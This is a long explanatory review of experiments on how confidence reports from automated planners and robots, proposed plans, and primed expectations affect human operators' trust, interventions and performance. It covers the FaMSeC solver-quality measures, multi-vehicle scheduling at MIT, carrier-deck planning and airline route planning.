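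Suppose the trusted solver averages 100 points and the planner 60, both with a standard deviation of 20, and rewards span 400 points. Then *H* is 0.63, *f* is 0.1 and *q* is −0.20. The last formula gives a solver quality of 0.98, which looks nearly perfect even though the planner scores 40 per cent less. The 2018 paper describes the scale as levelling off when *q* reaches about 1 or −1, which happens if *q* is multiplied by five but not if it is divided by five. Multiplying gives a more sensible 0.54, so the division is probably a misprint. The 2024 paper repeats it and also reverses the sign of *q*, so that a better solver would get a lower rating, which contradicts the paper's explanation. Anyone building a display from these formulas would need to correct both the division and the sign.

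The 2024 paper tests the measure on a delivery vehicle that has to cross a road network before pursuers catch it. On a network with 13 junctions, solvers that looked six or more steps ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine steps ahead. On a network with 45 junctions, solvers that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. An operator who had learned to trust the planner on small maps would have no reason to expect this, and a solver-quality warning could alert her.

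#### What the calculation can miss

The factors depend on one another. In one simulation, the vehicle had an easy road network, but its solver had stopped before finding a good plan. Outcome assessment correctly gave the lowest possible confidence, −1. Seen alone, that score would make the mission look impossible, when the solver only needed to run longer. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting solver quality alongside outcome assessment.

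Neither calculation can detect a fault in the model, because both rely on simulations based on that model. A planner whose model leaves out rough seas will simulate only calm crossings and report high confidence. Checking the planner's reports therefore requires real results or an independent simulation.

One such check is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. If the planner that was right on 75 of 100 recommendations gave all 100 a 75 per cent chance of being right, its Brier score would be 0.188. If it gave its "high" recommendations 90 per cent and its "low" ones 52.5 per cent, the score would be 0.154. Both sets of percentages match how often the planner is right, but only the second helps an operator decide which recommendations to check.

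### Reports before a mission

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested outcome assessment on 155 people recruited online. Each participant had to get a simulated ground robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive it themselves or let it drive, switching at any time, or they could abort the mission. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and falling into a crater ended the mission. The map showed only the robot's surroundings and the areas it had already explored.

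Before some missions, the screen showed the robot's confidence in reaching the goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". Some participants saw informed reports, which came from 100 simulated runs, and others saw reports chosen at random. Some had a robot that drove well, and others had one that chose its moves at random half the time. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of report or robot they had. Everyone also completed missions without reports.

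Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no reports. But participants also aborted more missions, so not all of the avoided failures became successes. Participants lost five bonus points for failing, three for aborting, and a tenth of a point for each move they drove manually. If the only alternative was to let the robot continue, a participant should have aborted only when the chance of failure was above 60 per cent. Driving 30 moves manually lost as many points as aborting. A cautious participant could therefore fail less often without earning more points.

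Participants also let the robot do significantly more of the driving after "good" and "very good" reports than after "bad" and "very bad" ones. The researchers measured this as the robot's moves minus the participant's, divided by the total, so −1 is fully manual driving and 1 is fully automatic.

The random reports had a similar influence. Participants tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate, so a robot with a faulty self-assessment could lead its operator to take over an easy drive or leave a dangerous one to the robot. Some of the informed reports may also have been too optimistic, because Conlon and colleagues describe the simulations as using the robot's normal driving rule, which would overstate the chances of success for robots that often moved at random.

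Informed reports did not significantly raise participants' trust. How well the robot drove had a large effect: average ratings for the good and poor drivers differed by about a standard deviation. The researchers suspect that the questionnaire measured trust in the robot's driving but not trust in its self-assessment.

Small changes in reported trust are not necessarily a failure. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to influence trust in AI systems, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) argue that designers should calibrate how people use a system rather than the trust they report. They cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise reported trust, but people's reliance on the system did not match that trust. In the robot experiment, by contrast, the reports changed who drove but hardly changed trust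 ratings.

Other experiments with FaMSeC support the finding that reports can help. Israelsen and colleagues describe one in which 255 people recruited online saw maps of delivery missions and decided whether to approve or cancel each. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a little for cancelling, and lost a lot if pursuers caught the vehicle. People who saw both outcome assessment and solver quality reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust.

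### Reports that change during a mission

A robot's confidence report from before a mission can go out of date. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a way to update it by comparing what the robot observes with what its model predicted. The comparison uses the surprise index, which is the total predicted probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the index falls below 0.05, the robot simulates the rest of the mission from its current position and reports a new confidence level.

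Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the number of craters a robot's sensors will detect: 70 per cent for two, 20 for one, 7 for three, 2 for four and 1 for none. If the robot detects one crater, the less likely outcomes add up to 10 per cent, so the index is 0.10 and the robot keeps its old report. If it detects three, the less likely outcomes add up to 3 per cent, so the index is 0.03 and the robot recalculates.

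With the threshold in this example, the robot would recalculate after detecting no craters, three or four, which would happen 10 per cent of the time even if the model were perfect. The robot may have enough computing power for this, but an operator with several vehicles would not want a message each time. A display could avoid most of these interruptions by showing a new report only when confidence has changed noticeably.

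Conlon and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a robot had to deliver cargo to one of three goals. It headed for whichever goal had the highest confidence. In some missions, the obstacles moved after ten time steps but the robot's map stayed the same. Across 100 attempts in each condition, robots that updated their confidence made more deliveries than those that calculated it once, but only when the obstacles moved. In a second test, confidence fell when new obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

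These simulations had no human operator. The robot did better when it acted on the updates, which shows that they carry useful information, but the simulations do not show that a busy person would notice the updates and respond well. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir later tested event-triggered reports with people and a physical robot in a study published in 2024. Israelsen and colleagues describe that study's results as similar to those of the earlier experiments, in which reports helped supervisors.

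### Why the results differ

The robot experiments found benefits, but the vehicle-choice experiment did not, even though its labels were accurate. The difference is most likely due to how much people could find out for themselves. The students had all the information they needed to choose the right vehicle, and most could do so without the planner. The robot's drivers could see only part of the map, so a report gave them information about the route that they could not get on their own.

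Participants who doubted the robot also had more useful alternatives. They could take the controls near a crater and hand them back afterwards, or give up the mission. Students who doubted the planner could only choose the other vehicle, and that choice was usually wrong even when the planner was only "somewhat" confident. To choose better, they had to check the evidence, which they could have done without a confidence label.

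Timing may have contributed. A report before a mission can inform several decisions, such as how carefully to drive and when to take over. The students received a new label for every choice, and it affected only that choice. But no experiment has varied timing alone, and reports before a mission may simply have suited a task with longer missions.

Coarse labels are a less convincing explanation. The students saw two levels and the robot's drivers saw five, but Bartlett and McCarley found that finer information didn't improve how people used an aid either. In their experiments, people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that expressed its certainty as a numerical rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1.

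The experiments also measured success differently. Conlon and colleagues counted failures, which an operator can reduce by being cautious. Tatasciore and colleagues counted both bad recommendations accepted and good ones refused, so their results also showed when operators refused good advice. If they had counted only bad recommendations accepted, the "somewhat" confident label would have looked useful in their experiment too.

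None of these experiments asked people to judge a full schedule for several vehicles, where confidence would be harder to use. In the invented example, the operator gained by judging doubtful cases herself. When an operator has no time to draft a schedule, the main alternative to a doubtful proposal is the plan the vehicles are already following. A low confidence figure for the proposal is then little use to her unless the display also shows one for the current plan, as with the pilots' choice of airports.

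## What happens when the best-scoring plan is not the best plan?

An operator who always accepts the highest-scoring plan can end up with a worse mission, and nothing on the screen warns her. The score measures only how well a plan fits the planner's formula. Judging whether the plans are good requires comparing them with something other than the score.

### Four ways a score can mislead

A formula can leave out a goal, as in the earlier example of the unsearched quarter of the map. Changing the weights can't fix this if no weight stands for the missing goal.

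A formula can also contain the right goals with the wrong weights. Suppose plan P rates 0.8 for area coverage and 0.5 for target tracking, while plan Q rates 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, Q scores 1.4 and P scores 1.3. If the operator then receives a message that area coverage matters twice as much as tracking, P should score 2.1 and Q 1.9, but the performance plot will still show Q ahead until the operator changes the objective function. The on-off switches in the MIT simulation can't double a goal's weight, although switching tracking off would put P ahead.

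The score can also mislead because each vehicle in the MIT simulation plans its search only four waypoints ahead. For example, the four nearest waypoints might be worth 7 points in total, with nothing of value beyond them, while an area worth 20 points lies past four empty waypoints in another direction. The vehicle would stay nearby, because that scores 7 points over four waypoints and crossing to the richer area scores 0, even though crossing would score 20 points to 7 over eight waypoints. An operator who adds a search task in the far area extends what Clare calls the planner's "effective planning horizon".

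Even a complete formula with the right weights can use only the information available when the planner computed the plan. In the MIT mission, chat messages reveal whether unknown targets are friendly or hostile. A plan computed before such a message may send a vehicle after a boat that no longer matters. A new plan won't help until the operator corrects the boat's label.

### The obedient operator

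Clare tested what the MIT planner could achieve without guidance by running a mission with an "obedient" operator, who accepted every proposed plan and never intervened. The operator still identified targets, read messages and approved attacks. The vehicles searched 56.2 per cent of the map.

In Clare's 2013 experiment, 48 people each ran two missions after receiving different information about the planner. Of the 96 missions, 80 (83 per cent) did better than the obedient operator and 16 (17 per cent) did worse. The participants covered 63.0 per cent of the map on average, and the best mission reached 85.0 per cent. The 30 people in the 2012 experiment averaged 61.7 per cent.

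These percentages understate how much the best operators added, because new ground gets harder to find as the mission goes on. Clare describes the search with a simple formula:

Rate of searching new ground = (*A* + *H*) × *U*

*A* is the search speed under the planner alone, *H* is what the operator adds or takes away, and *U* is the share of the map that nobody has searched yet. The map has 4,150 cells, and Clare estimated *A* from the obedient mission at 2.9 cells per second. If *A* + *H* stays constant, the share of the map searched after *t* seconds is

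1 − exp[−(*A* + *H*) × *t* / 4,150]

With *H* at zero, this gives 57 per cent after 20 minutes, close to the actual result. Covering 63 per cent requires an *H* of about 0.5, which makes the search roughly a fifth faster. A mission that covers 85 per cent requires about 3.7, so its operator contributed more than the planner did. The vehicles in that mission spent less of their time over ground they had already searched, but did not travel any faster.

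*H* can also be negative. A mission that covers only half the map has an *H* of about −0.5, meaning the operator's changes reduced the team's search speed by about a sixth. Those 16 missions are the clearest sign in the MIT experiments that intervening can do harm.

But the benchmark is rough. It comes from a single mission, and a second obedient mission might have covered a few points more or less, which would change whether some of the 96 missions beat it. It also measures only area coverage, and someone who obeyed an order to track targets would have covered less ground for a good reason. Finally, it applies to whole missions, so an operator could accept several bad plans and still beat it.

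### Rules of thumb on a carrier deck

Many organisations that might adopt a planner already have people who do the job without one, so their results are another useful benchmark. Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues made this comparison in 2013 with DCAP, the aircraft carrier deck planner described earlier, in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*.

DCAP's planner is an integer linear program. It treats every possible start time for every task as a yes-or-no choice and looks for the combination with the lowest total score. A task's score is its completion time multiplied by the priority of its aircraft, from 1 to 5. An aircraft with a leak gets a 5. The plan must also meet fixed limits, such as the latest time a leaking aircraft can land.

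The alternative was a set of nine rules of thumb, which the researchers drew from interviews with more than two dozen experienced Navy personnel. One rule is to change the schedule as little as possible, and another is to spread the work evenly across the deck. Under a third, an aircraft losing fuel should land at once, while one losing hydraulic fluid should wait, because it may crash or block the landing strip and leave the others in the air.

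The same operator used both methods in three simulated scenarios, with 30 runs of each scenario for each method.

| Scenario | Mission time with rules | Mission time with planner | Aircraft leaking fuel, with rules | Aircraft leaking fuel, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 aircraft launch and a catapult fails | No significant difference | No significant difference | None | None |
| 20 aircraft land, one leaking fuel and one leaking hydraulic fluid | 55.5 minutes | 54.4 minutes | Moves up 11 places | Moves up 1 place |
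| 18 aircraft land, one leaking fuel, and two others launch | 45.9 minutes | 47.2 minutes | Moves to the front | Moves up 1 place |

Across the three scenarios, the rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the planner on three, with no significant difference on the other three. The measures included mission time, how long crew and aircraft were active, and how soon the leaking aircraft landed.

The planner lost because of what its scoring formula left out, not because it searched badly. By that formula, its plans were within about 2 per cent of the best possible in the first and last scenarios and matched the best in the second. In the last scenario, the planner changed the landing order of almost every aircraft. Each change took a little time and could delay the aircraft behind, but the formula had no term for these delays. In the catapult scenario, the planner used average arrival times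 for the crew instead of their actual positions on deck, and its schedules kept each crew member active for about a minute longer.

Most of the differences were small, though, and the planner's schedules caused no serious problems. In the second scenario, the planner saved a minute by keeping the aircraft with the fuel leak in the air longer, and that aircraft still landed in time. Ryan and colleagues suggest that deck schedules may allow more flexibility than the experts assume.

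That may be true, but 30 runs can't show that the experts' caution is unnecessary. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening in each run, about three in four sets of 30 runs would not include one. The simulation was also hard to check against reality, because the Navy publishes no detailed data on deck operations. The tally of 11 measures to three is itself a scoring formula that gives an extra minute of crew time the same weight as the safety of a leaking aircraft.

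### Pilots with a poor suggestion

The rules of thumb gave the deck operator an independent way to make a plan. An operator who sees only the planner's proposal has to notice when something is wrong with it. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested whether experts notice such problems.

In one experiment, 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, rerouted flights around storms. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also have the computer find the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each problem began.

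In the third of four problems, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, and its route ran east between two severe storms that could have grown and merged. A western route was better. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who received it automatically.

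A NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but this compares four pilots with one. If the designs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 30 per cent of the time. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith and colleagues (1997) concluded from both groups that an early suggestion affects how people assess a situation and compare their options, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

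Of the ten pilots who received the suggestion, nine worked out detailed routes in more than one direction before deciding, compared with five of the pilots who could only sketch and three of those who could ask for a route. Several of the pilots who received the suggestion then noticed moderate turbulence in the last third of the western route, rejected it for that reason alone, and fell back on the eastern route without asking whether the forecast there might be wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for this behaviour because it doesn't explain how people who had checked the alternatives still chose badly.

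Results from their first problem may partly explain this. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose each waypoint in turn, which led them to zoom in on the place where the shortest route passed close to a storm. Six of the ten chose a route farther from the storm. In each of the other two groups, nine of ten took the computer's closer route, often after a glance at the national map. Both routes were reasonable in that case, but only the pilots who sketched a route had a reason to look closely at the risky part.

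Removing the suggestions would have caused other errors. In the second problem, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose a route into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots chose the better route. In the third problem, one pilot's sketched route around the whole storm used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

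Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to examine the weather to choose between them. They add that pilots might still fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

### Anchoring on a proposed plan

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given value and adjust it too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 for numerical estimates, but a proposed plan can also act as an anchor. Suppose a proposal assigns ten tasks and gets four of them wrong. An operator who edits it might fix two of the errors and end up with eight tasks right. If she would have got nine right starting from a blank screen, the proposal has made her plan worse. Distrust may not help her much, because she can know that a plan contains errors without knowing which assignments are wrong.

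Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, found a pattern that fits this account. They asked 247 people online to send delivery trucks to the regions that would earn the most money. Each person worked through four maps, each with a plan from a different simulated aid. The plans earned 100, 80, 60 or 40 per cent of the best possible total. People could change a plan before submitting it and had no time limit.

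People could tell that some aids were more accurate than others. They trusted the 40 per cent aid significantly less than the perfect one and tended to rank the more accurate aids higher. Yet they did significantly worse with each of the three imperfect aids than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the flawed plans even when they recognised that the plans were flawed.

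The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody worked without an aid. A perfect plan raises results even without anchoring, because people can copy it. Anchoring would be evident if people with a bad plan did worse than people with no plan. If people working alone reached 70 per cent of the best total, for example, a result of 60 per cent with the worst aid would point to anchoring. Anchoring should also make a 40 per cent plan more damaging than an 80 per cent one, but the only significant differences were between the perfect aid and the others.

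Other results suggest that people did not depend entirely on the aids. Their average performance on the four maps ranged from 72.5 to 76.9 per cent. If Frame and colleagues measured this on the same scale as the aids' accuracy, people did slightly better than the 70 per cent they would have averaged by accepting everything the aids suggested. The link between an aid's accuracy and people's own performance was weak, and by the third map it was no longer significant. Perhaps people had learned to rely on the aids less, since their trust fell over the same period.

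Participants who said they were more familiar with algorithms or with route planning trusted the aids more and performed worse. They were online volunteers rating their own knowledge, so the result may not apply to professional dispatchers.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found a similar difficulty with plans that look sensible. In the study, 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out with other software. Involving people in the planning and execution helped them fix some errors, but it did not calibrate their trust, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible. In some tasks their involvement made the plan worse, as some operators' interventions seem to have done in the MIT mission.

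### Which mistakes cost trust?

A planner can mislead an operator by proposing a bad plan or by failing to propose a good one. In the MIT simulation, a false alarm occurs when the button flashes for a plan that would serve the mission worse, and a miss occurs when a much better plan exists but the button does not flash.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) compared false alarms with misses in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, an experiment published in *Human Factors* in February. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a presentation on the same work, Yamani (2025) reports that the aid was right either all the time or 70 per cent of the time, and that the 70 per cent aids were prone to either false alarms or misses.

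False alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts but affected behaviour differently. People followed warnings less often when the aid was prone to false alarms, and those using an aid prone to misses were less willing to assume that all was well when it gave no warning. Yamani also reports that trust explained part of the effect on how people responded to warnings, but not the effect on how they responded when there was no warning.

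If schedulers have the same effects, an operator who has opened several worthless proposals will start to ignore the flashing button, even when it signals a good plan. An operator who has discovered that the planner overlooks good plans will request new plans without waiting for the button to flash. But Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, whereas an operator using the MIT screen can inspect a bad proposal but cannot see a plan that the planner never found. Operators would probably notice more of the false alarms and lose more trust over them. The error rate also matters, and Yamani describes the 30 per cent in these experiments as unrealistically high.

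## How do expectations of the planner change how often operators intervene?

Operators who expect less of the planner tend to steer it more. In the MIT simulation, more steering usually coincided with operators searching more of the map, so researchers tried lowering operators' expectations. Overall, this made no difference to how much of the map they searched. The published claim that lower expectations improved performance by 10 per cent is based on a comparison of 11 people who often played video games.

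An operator's expectations of a planner come partly from its mistakes. They may also come from a general dislike of drones, habits from gaming, or something a colleague said about the planner.

### Agreeing on when to replan

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested how often the planner should prompt operators to consider a new plan. The prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and operators could also ask for a plan at any time. Rapid replanning increased their workload and led to worse results.

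At least a third of operators ignored the set intervals between plans, according to a later paper by Clare and colleagues, and operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds. About 35 per cent said that the planner frustrated them. Operators who worked with the planner's prompts performed better and had less workload than those who ignored them.

Cummings and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of consensus between operator and planner about when a new plan is worth considering. Suppose the planner prompts the operator to review a plan every 120 seconds, but she is impatient and asks for one every 20 seconds. In ten minutes she reviews 30 plans instead of five. At eight seconds each, her reviews take four minutes instead of 40 seconds, leaving her less time to identify targets.

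Poor performance was also more common among people with negative attitudes to uncrewed aircraft in general. People with gaming experience tended to collaborate more with the planner and performed better. The experimenters could assign the prompts but not attitudes or gaming experience, so these findings show only that both were correlated with performance.

### The best and worst of 60 missions

In the 2010 study, operators who went along with the planner did better. Clare later found signs that such operators did worse in the 60 missions from the 30-person experiment on adjustable aims, where prompts did not come at set intervals.

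Clare clustered the missions by how much of the map the vehicles had searched by the end, then compared the 11 missions in the best group with the 26 in the worst. The comparison left out the 23 in between.

| | Best 11 missions compared with worst 26 | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Replans | More | 0.3% |
| Time spent reviewing new plans | Less | 2.2% |
| Search tasks added | More | Less than 0.1% |
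| Satisfaction with the planner's plans | Lower | 0.7% |
| Share of time busy | No significant difference | |

The experiment did not measure trust, so Clare used satisfaction as a substitute. Operators rated the planner's plans from 1 to 5 after each mission, and nobody gave a 5. Across the missions, lower satisfaction was moderately correlated with adding more search tasks (r = −0.394). Differences in satisfaction account for roughly a sixth of the variation in the number of search tasks added.

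In Clare's explanation, the best operators realised early that the planner was suboptimal. An operator who knows that it neglects distant areas will send vehicles there, whereas one who assumes that it is searching adequately will not intervene.

The data fit this account but also fit others. Operators gave their ratings at the end of the mission, so steering may have caused the dissatisfaction. An operator who adds 30 search tasks has more chances to see the planner leave one out than one who adds five.

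The results also depend on how performance is measured. Search tasks send vehicles to new ground, which directly adds to area coverage. When Clare grouped the same missions by the number of targets found, the best and worst groups did not differ significantly in any of the operators' actions. Steering may have helped the vehicles cover ground without helping them find more targets.

The best operators replanned often, but they spent less time on each plan and were no busier than the worst operators. This seems compatible with the 2010 result, in which replanning did harm when it took up too much of the operator's time.

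### How a gap in performance could lead to interventions

Clare built the explanation into a computer simulation called the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling model. It works as a loop:

1. The operator expects the team to perform at a certain level.
2. After a delay, she notices how well it is actually performing.
3. If performance is below her expectations, her trust in the planner gradually falls.
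4. As her trust falls, she intervenes more often.
5. Her interventions speed up the search, which narrows the gap.

The operator's expectations also drift towards the performance she sees, so the gap between the two can close without the planner improving. Her interventions become less effective if she is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose two operators have each searched 30 per cent of the map after five minutes. The one who expected 40 per cent starts adding search tasks, while the one who expected 30 per cent leaves the planner alone. They intervene at different rates even though the planner has performed equally well for both.

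The loop separates a high opinion of the planner from a high standard for the mission, though people might call both "high expectations". Operators with a high opinion of the planner trust it more and intervene less, while a high standard for the mission widens the gap, which lowers trust and leads to more interventions. Operators intervene most when they have a low opinion of the planner and a high standard for the result.

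In the model, results were best when simulated operators began with trust of about 25 to 50 per cent, on a scale that has no practical meaning outside the model. They intervened about 3.5 to 5.5 times every two minutes, measured by the search tasks they added. Operators who began with less trust overloaded themselves, while those who began with more left too much to the planner.

Clare cites the earlier experiments with prompts as support for this rate. The support is weak because those experiments varied how often operators were prompted to replan, not how often operators added search tasks. Results were also worse when prompts were more frequent.

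The best level of trust also depends on the planner. The model assumes that more search tasks help, with diminishing returns, because that was true of the MIT planner. Clare also simulated a system that needs time to settle after each command, like the robot swarms described earlier. In that version, area coverage dropped sharply when initial trust was below 50 per cent, because frequent interventions disrupted the vehicles.

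### Praise and complaints from earlier users

To test the explanation, Clare ran the 48-person experiment mentioned earlier. The participants were students and researchers at MIT, 35 men and 13 women, aged 18 to 32. After a tutorial, a 15-minute practice session and a short test, each ran two 20-minute missions. They earned $10 an hour, and the best performer won a $100 gift card.

The experiment had a 3 × 2 × 2 design, meaning that it varied one factor in three ways and two others in two ways each:

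- **Advance information.** Before the missions, a third of participants read praise for the planner, a third read complaints about it, and a third read nothing.
- **Reference line.** The performance plot compared area coverage with a high line for half of the participants and a low line for the rest.
- **Delay.** Each participant ran one mission with an up-to-date plot and one with a plot that was two minutes behind.

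Every two minutes, participants used an on-screen window to rate from 1 to 7 how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the planner. Clare calculated the gap between expected and perceived performance from the first two ratings.

The praise and the complaints were each six real comments from people who had used the simulation before. The praise described the planner as fast, intuitive, easy to use and smart. The complaints mentioned poor decisions, plans the commenters disagreed with, and a wish to assign tasks by hand. Giving people information like this to shift their trust is called priming.

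Clare cites research by Dzindolet, Lacson and their colleagues in which the wording of facts about an aid subtly changed how much people relied on it. Some participants read that the aid made about half as many errors as most people, while others read that it made about ten errors in 200 trials. The participants only had to detect signals, which is much simpler than supervising several vehicles.

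The model predicted that people who read complaints would search 68.6 per cent of the map, compared with 62.7 per cent for those who read nothing and 60.3 per cent for those who read praise. This relied on Clare's generous assumption that reading complaints would lower a newcomer's trust by 23 per cent. She took that figure from the people who wrote the complaints, who had been 23 per cent less satisfied with the planner than average.

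Only the praise changed trust as intended:

| Comparison of trust ratings | Before the missions | During the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Praise against no comments | 13.8% higher | 14.9% higher |
| Praise against complaints | 20.7% higher | 24.2% higher |
| Complaints against no comments | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Clare suggests that people may trust a planner more on someone else's word, but may need to work with it themselves before they trust it less. The comments may also have been too mild. Another possibility is that everyone had already tried the planner in practice before giving these ratings, so the complaints may have described faults that people who read no comments had also noticed.

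After both missions, a 12-question survey found no significant difference in trust between the three groups. Clare concluded that the effect of the comments had worn off. It may have, but the average difference during the missions was no smaller than the difference before them. The survey used different questions and may have been less sensitive to the change.

Praise also raised participants' expectations of the system, by 10 per cent compared with no comments and 13 per cent compared with complaints. In the model, higher expectations widen the gap and lead to more interventions, which would partly cancel the effect of higher trust.

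Area coverage was almost the same in all three groups, with no sign that complaints improved the search or that praise harmed it. Chance alone would nearly always produce larger differences (*F* = 0.016, *p* = 0.984).

But reading complaints may have made serious mistakes more common. In 14 of the 96 missions, participants destroyed a friendly target or attacked when the rules forbade it, and 11 of those missions came from the group that read complaints. Each person ran two missions, so as few as six people could account for all 11. Even then, so many of the errors would fall in that group by chance no more than about 3 per cent of the time.

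Clare suggests that people who read complaints may have been frustrated with the planner, may have expected to do badly and stopped trying, or may have had less attention to spare and missed the rules. The third explanation has some support, because the complaints group took 61 per cent longer than the praise group to answer one chat message and 46 per cent longer to answer another. However, three similar tests found no difference, and the groups were busy for about the same share of the mission.

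### Trust at the start of a mission

The trust ratings are better evidence about early trust than the satisfaction scores, because participants first rated their trust one minute into each mission. Clare again grouped the missions by area coverage. The vehicles searched an average of 75.6 per cent of the map in the 17 best missions and 49.6 per cent in the 15 worst.

The best performers' trust started fairly low and stayed about the same. The worst performers' trust started higher and fell during the mission until the two groups no longer differed significantly. These patterns differed significantly (*p* = 0.006), but the groups' average trust over the whole mission did not.

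Clare's explanation predicts this result, because it holds that the weaker operators learned the planner's limits too late to catch up. But nobody assigned participants to high or low initial trust. Participants who understood the planner well after practice might have both trusted it less and searched better, without the lower trust causing the better search.

Among the people who seldom played video games, however, the fifteen who began with high trust did not differ significantly from the four who began with low trust in area coverage, replanning or search tasks. With only four people in one group, this comparison could have missed even a large effect.

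### The 10 per cent gain among gamers

Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) published the priming results in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Their abstract reports that lowering gamers' initial trust to a more appropriate level improved performance by 10 per cent, compared with gamers primed for higher trust. It does not mention that area coverage was the same across the full groups.

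The gain comes from an analysis that Clare made after seeing the overall results. Gamers had used the interface faster than other people, and more of them had happened to end up with the low reference line. Both facts were good reasons to look at gamers separately. Eighteen participants played at least weekly, and 11 of them had read either praise or complaints:

| | People | Missions | Average area coverage |
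|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers who read complaints | 5 | 10 | 66.0% |
| Gamers who read praise | 6 | 12 | 59.6% |

The difference is 6.4 percentage points, or about 10 per cent of the coverage itself.

These gamers' behavior during the missions makes the result more believable. Those who read complaints replanned more often and added more search tasks than those who read praise, and they tended to spend less time on each plan. The best operators in the earlier 60 missions had done the same. Gamers also gave slightly higher trust ratings than other people on average, so they may have had more to gain from a warning.

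However, the difference in area coverage was not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.086). A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the averages and their spread, runs from 1.5 points worse with complaints to 14 points better. This interval is too narrow because it treats two missions by the same person as independent.

The *p*-value drops to 0.046 if the comparison includes only gamers who saw the low reference line. Each side then has eight missions, flown by four people. Researchers who test enough subgroups will probably find a *p*-value below 0.05 even when there is no real effect, so this result adds little.

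It is also unclear whether the complaints helped or the praise did harm. Gamers who read complaints did not trust the planner significantly less than gamers who read nothing, and neither primed group differed significantly from the unprimed gamers in area coverage. The data could equally support advice to warn gamers about the planner or advice not to praise it.

If the complaints and praise groups both averaged about 63 per cent, as their near-identical results suggest, a gain among gamers must have come with a loss among the other participants, who would have averaged about 62 per cent in the complaints group and about 65 per cent in the praise group. Clare found no significant effect among these other participants, so that gap may be due to chance, but the gap among gamers may be too.

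Clare notes that the model's predictions for the three groups were within one standard error of the gamers' results. But the standard errors were large, about 2.7 percentage points for each of the two primed groups. The model's predictions were also for operators in general, and it was wrong about how the comments affected them.

A new experiment could settle the question by recruiting gamers from the start. If the true difference is 6.4 points, testing about 30 people in each group, with one mission per person, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Adding a third group that read nothing would show whether reading complaints helps or reading praise harms.

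The gaming results from 2010 and 2013 also differ. In 2010, gamers worked more closely with the planner and did better. In 2013, gaming frequency had almost no correlation with area coverage (0.008). Following the planner may have helped more when the alternative was constant replanning than when the planner needed help with the search.

### What operators expected the planner to do

The participants' written comments show where their expectations differed from the planner's decisions. When asked how their trust had changed, 42 per cent said it had fallen, 17 per cent said it had risen, 21 per cent said it had done both, and 17 per cent reported no change. The rest did not answer. These proportions did not depend on which comments people had read beforehand.

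Many participants expected vehicles to follow logical paths. One lost trust after every "path on the screen that I was not expecting". Another objected when a vehicle went east even though most of the west was still unsearched. Many also expected the planner to assign every important task, and lost trust when it left out a high-priority task but included a less important one. About a third of participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves.

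Some of these complaints were probably justified, since the planner did neglect distant areas. Others may have been about sensible decisions, such as sending vehicles back over ground they had already searched because targets move. Searching the same ground again looks wasteful to an operator who is trying to fill in the map, and it doesn't increase area coverage.

The planner also accounts for each vehicle's fuel, speed and abilities. Suppose a high-priority search at sea needs the boat, but the boat has to refuel first. The planner might leave that search out for now and assign a nearby aircraft a low-priority search on land. An operator who sees only the priorities would think the planner had reversed them.

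Losing trust over such a decision could still lead an operator to add search tasks in neglected areas and so cover more of the map. Her trust would be lower for the wrong reason, even though the result was better. This is one reason a good area-coverage figure does not show that an operator's trust is well calibrated.

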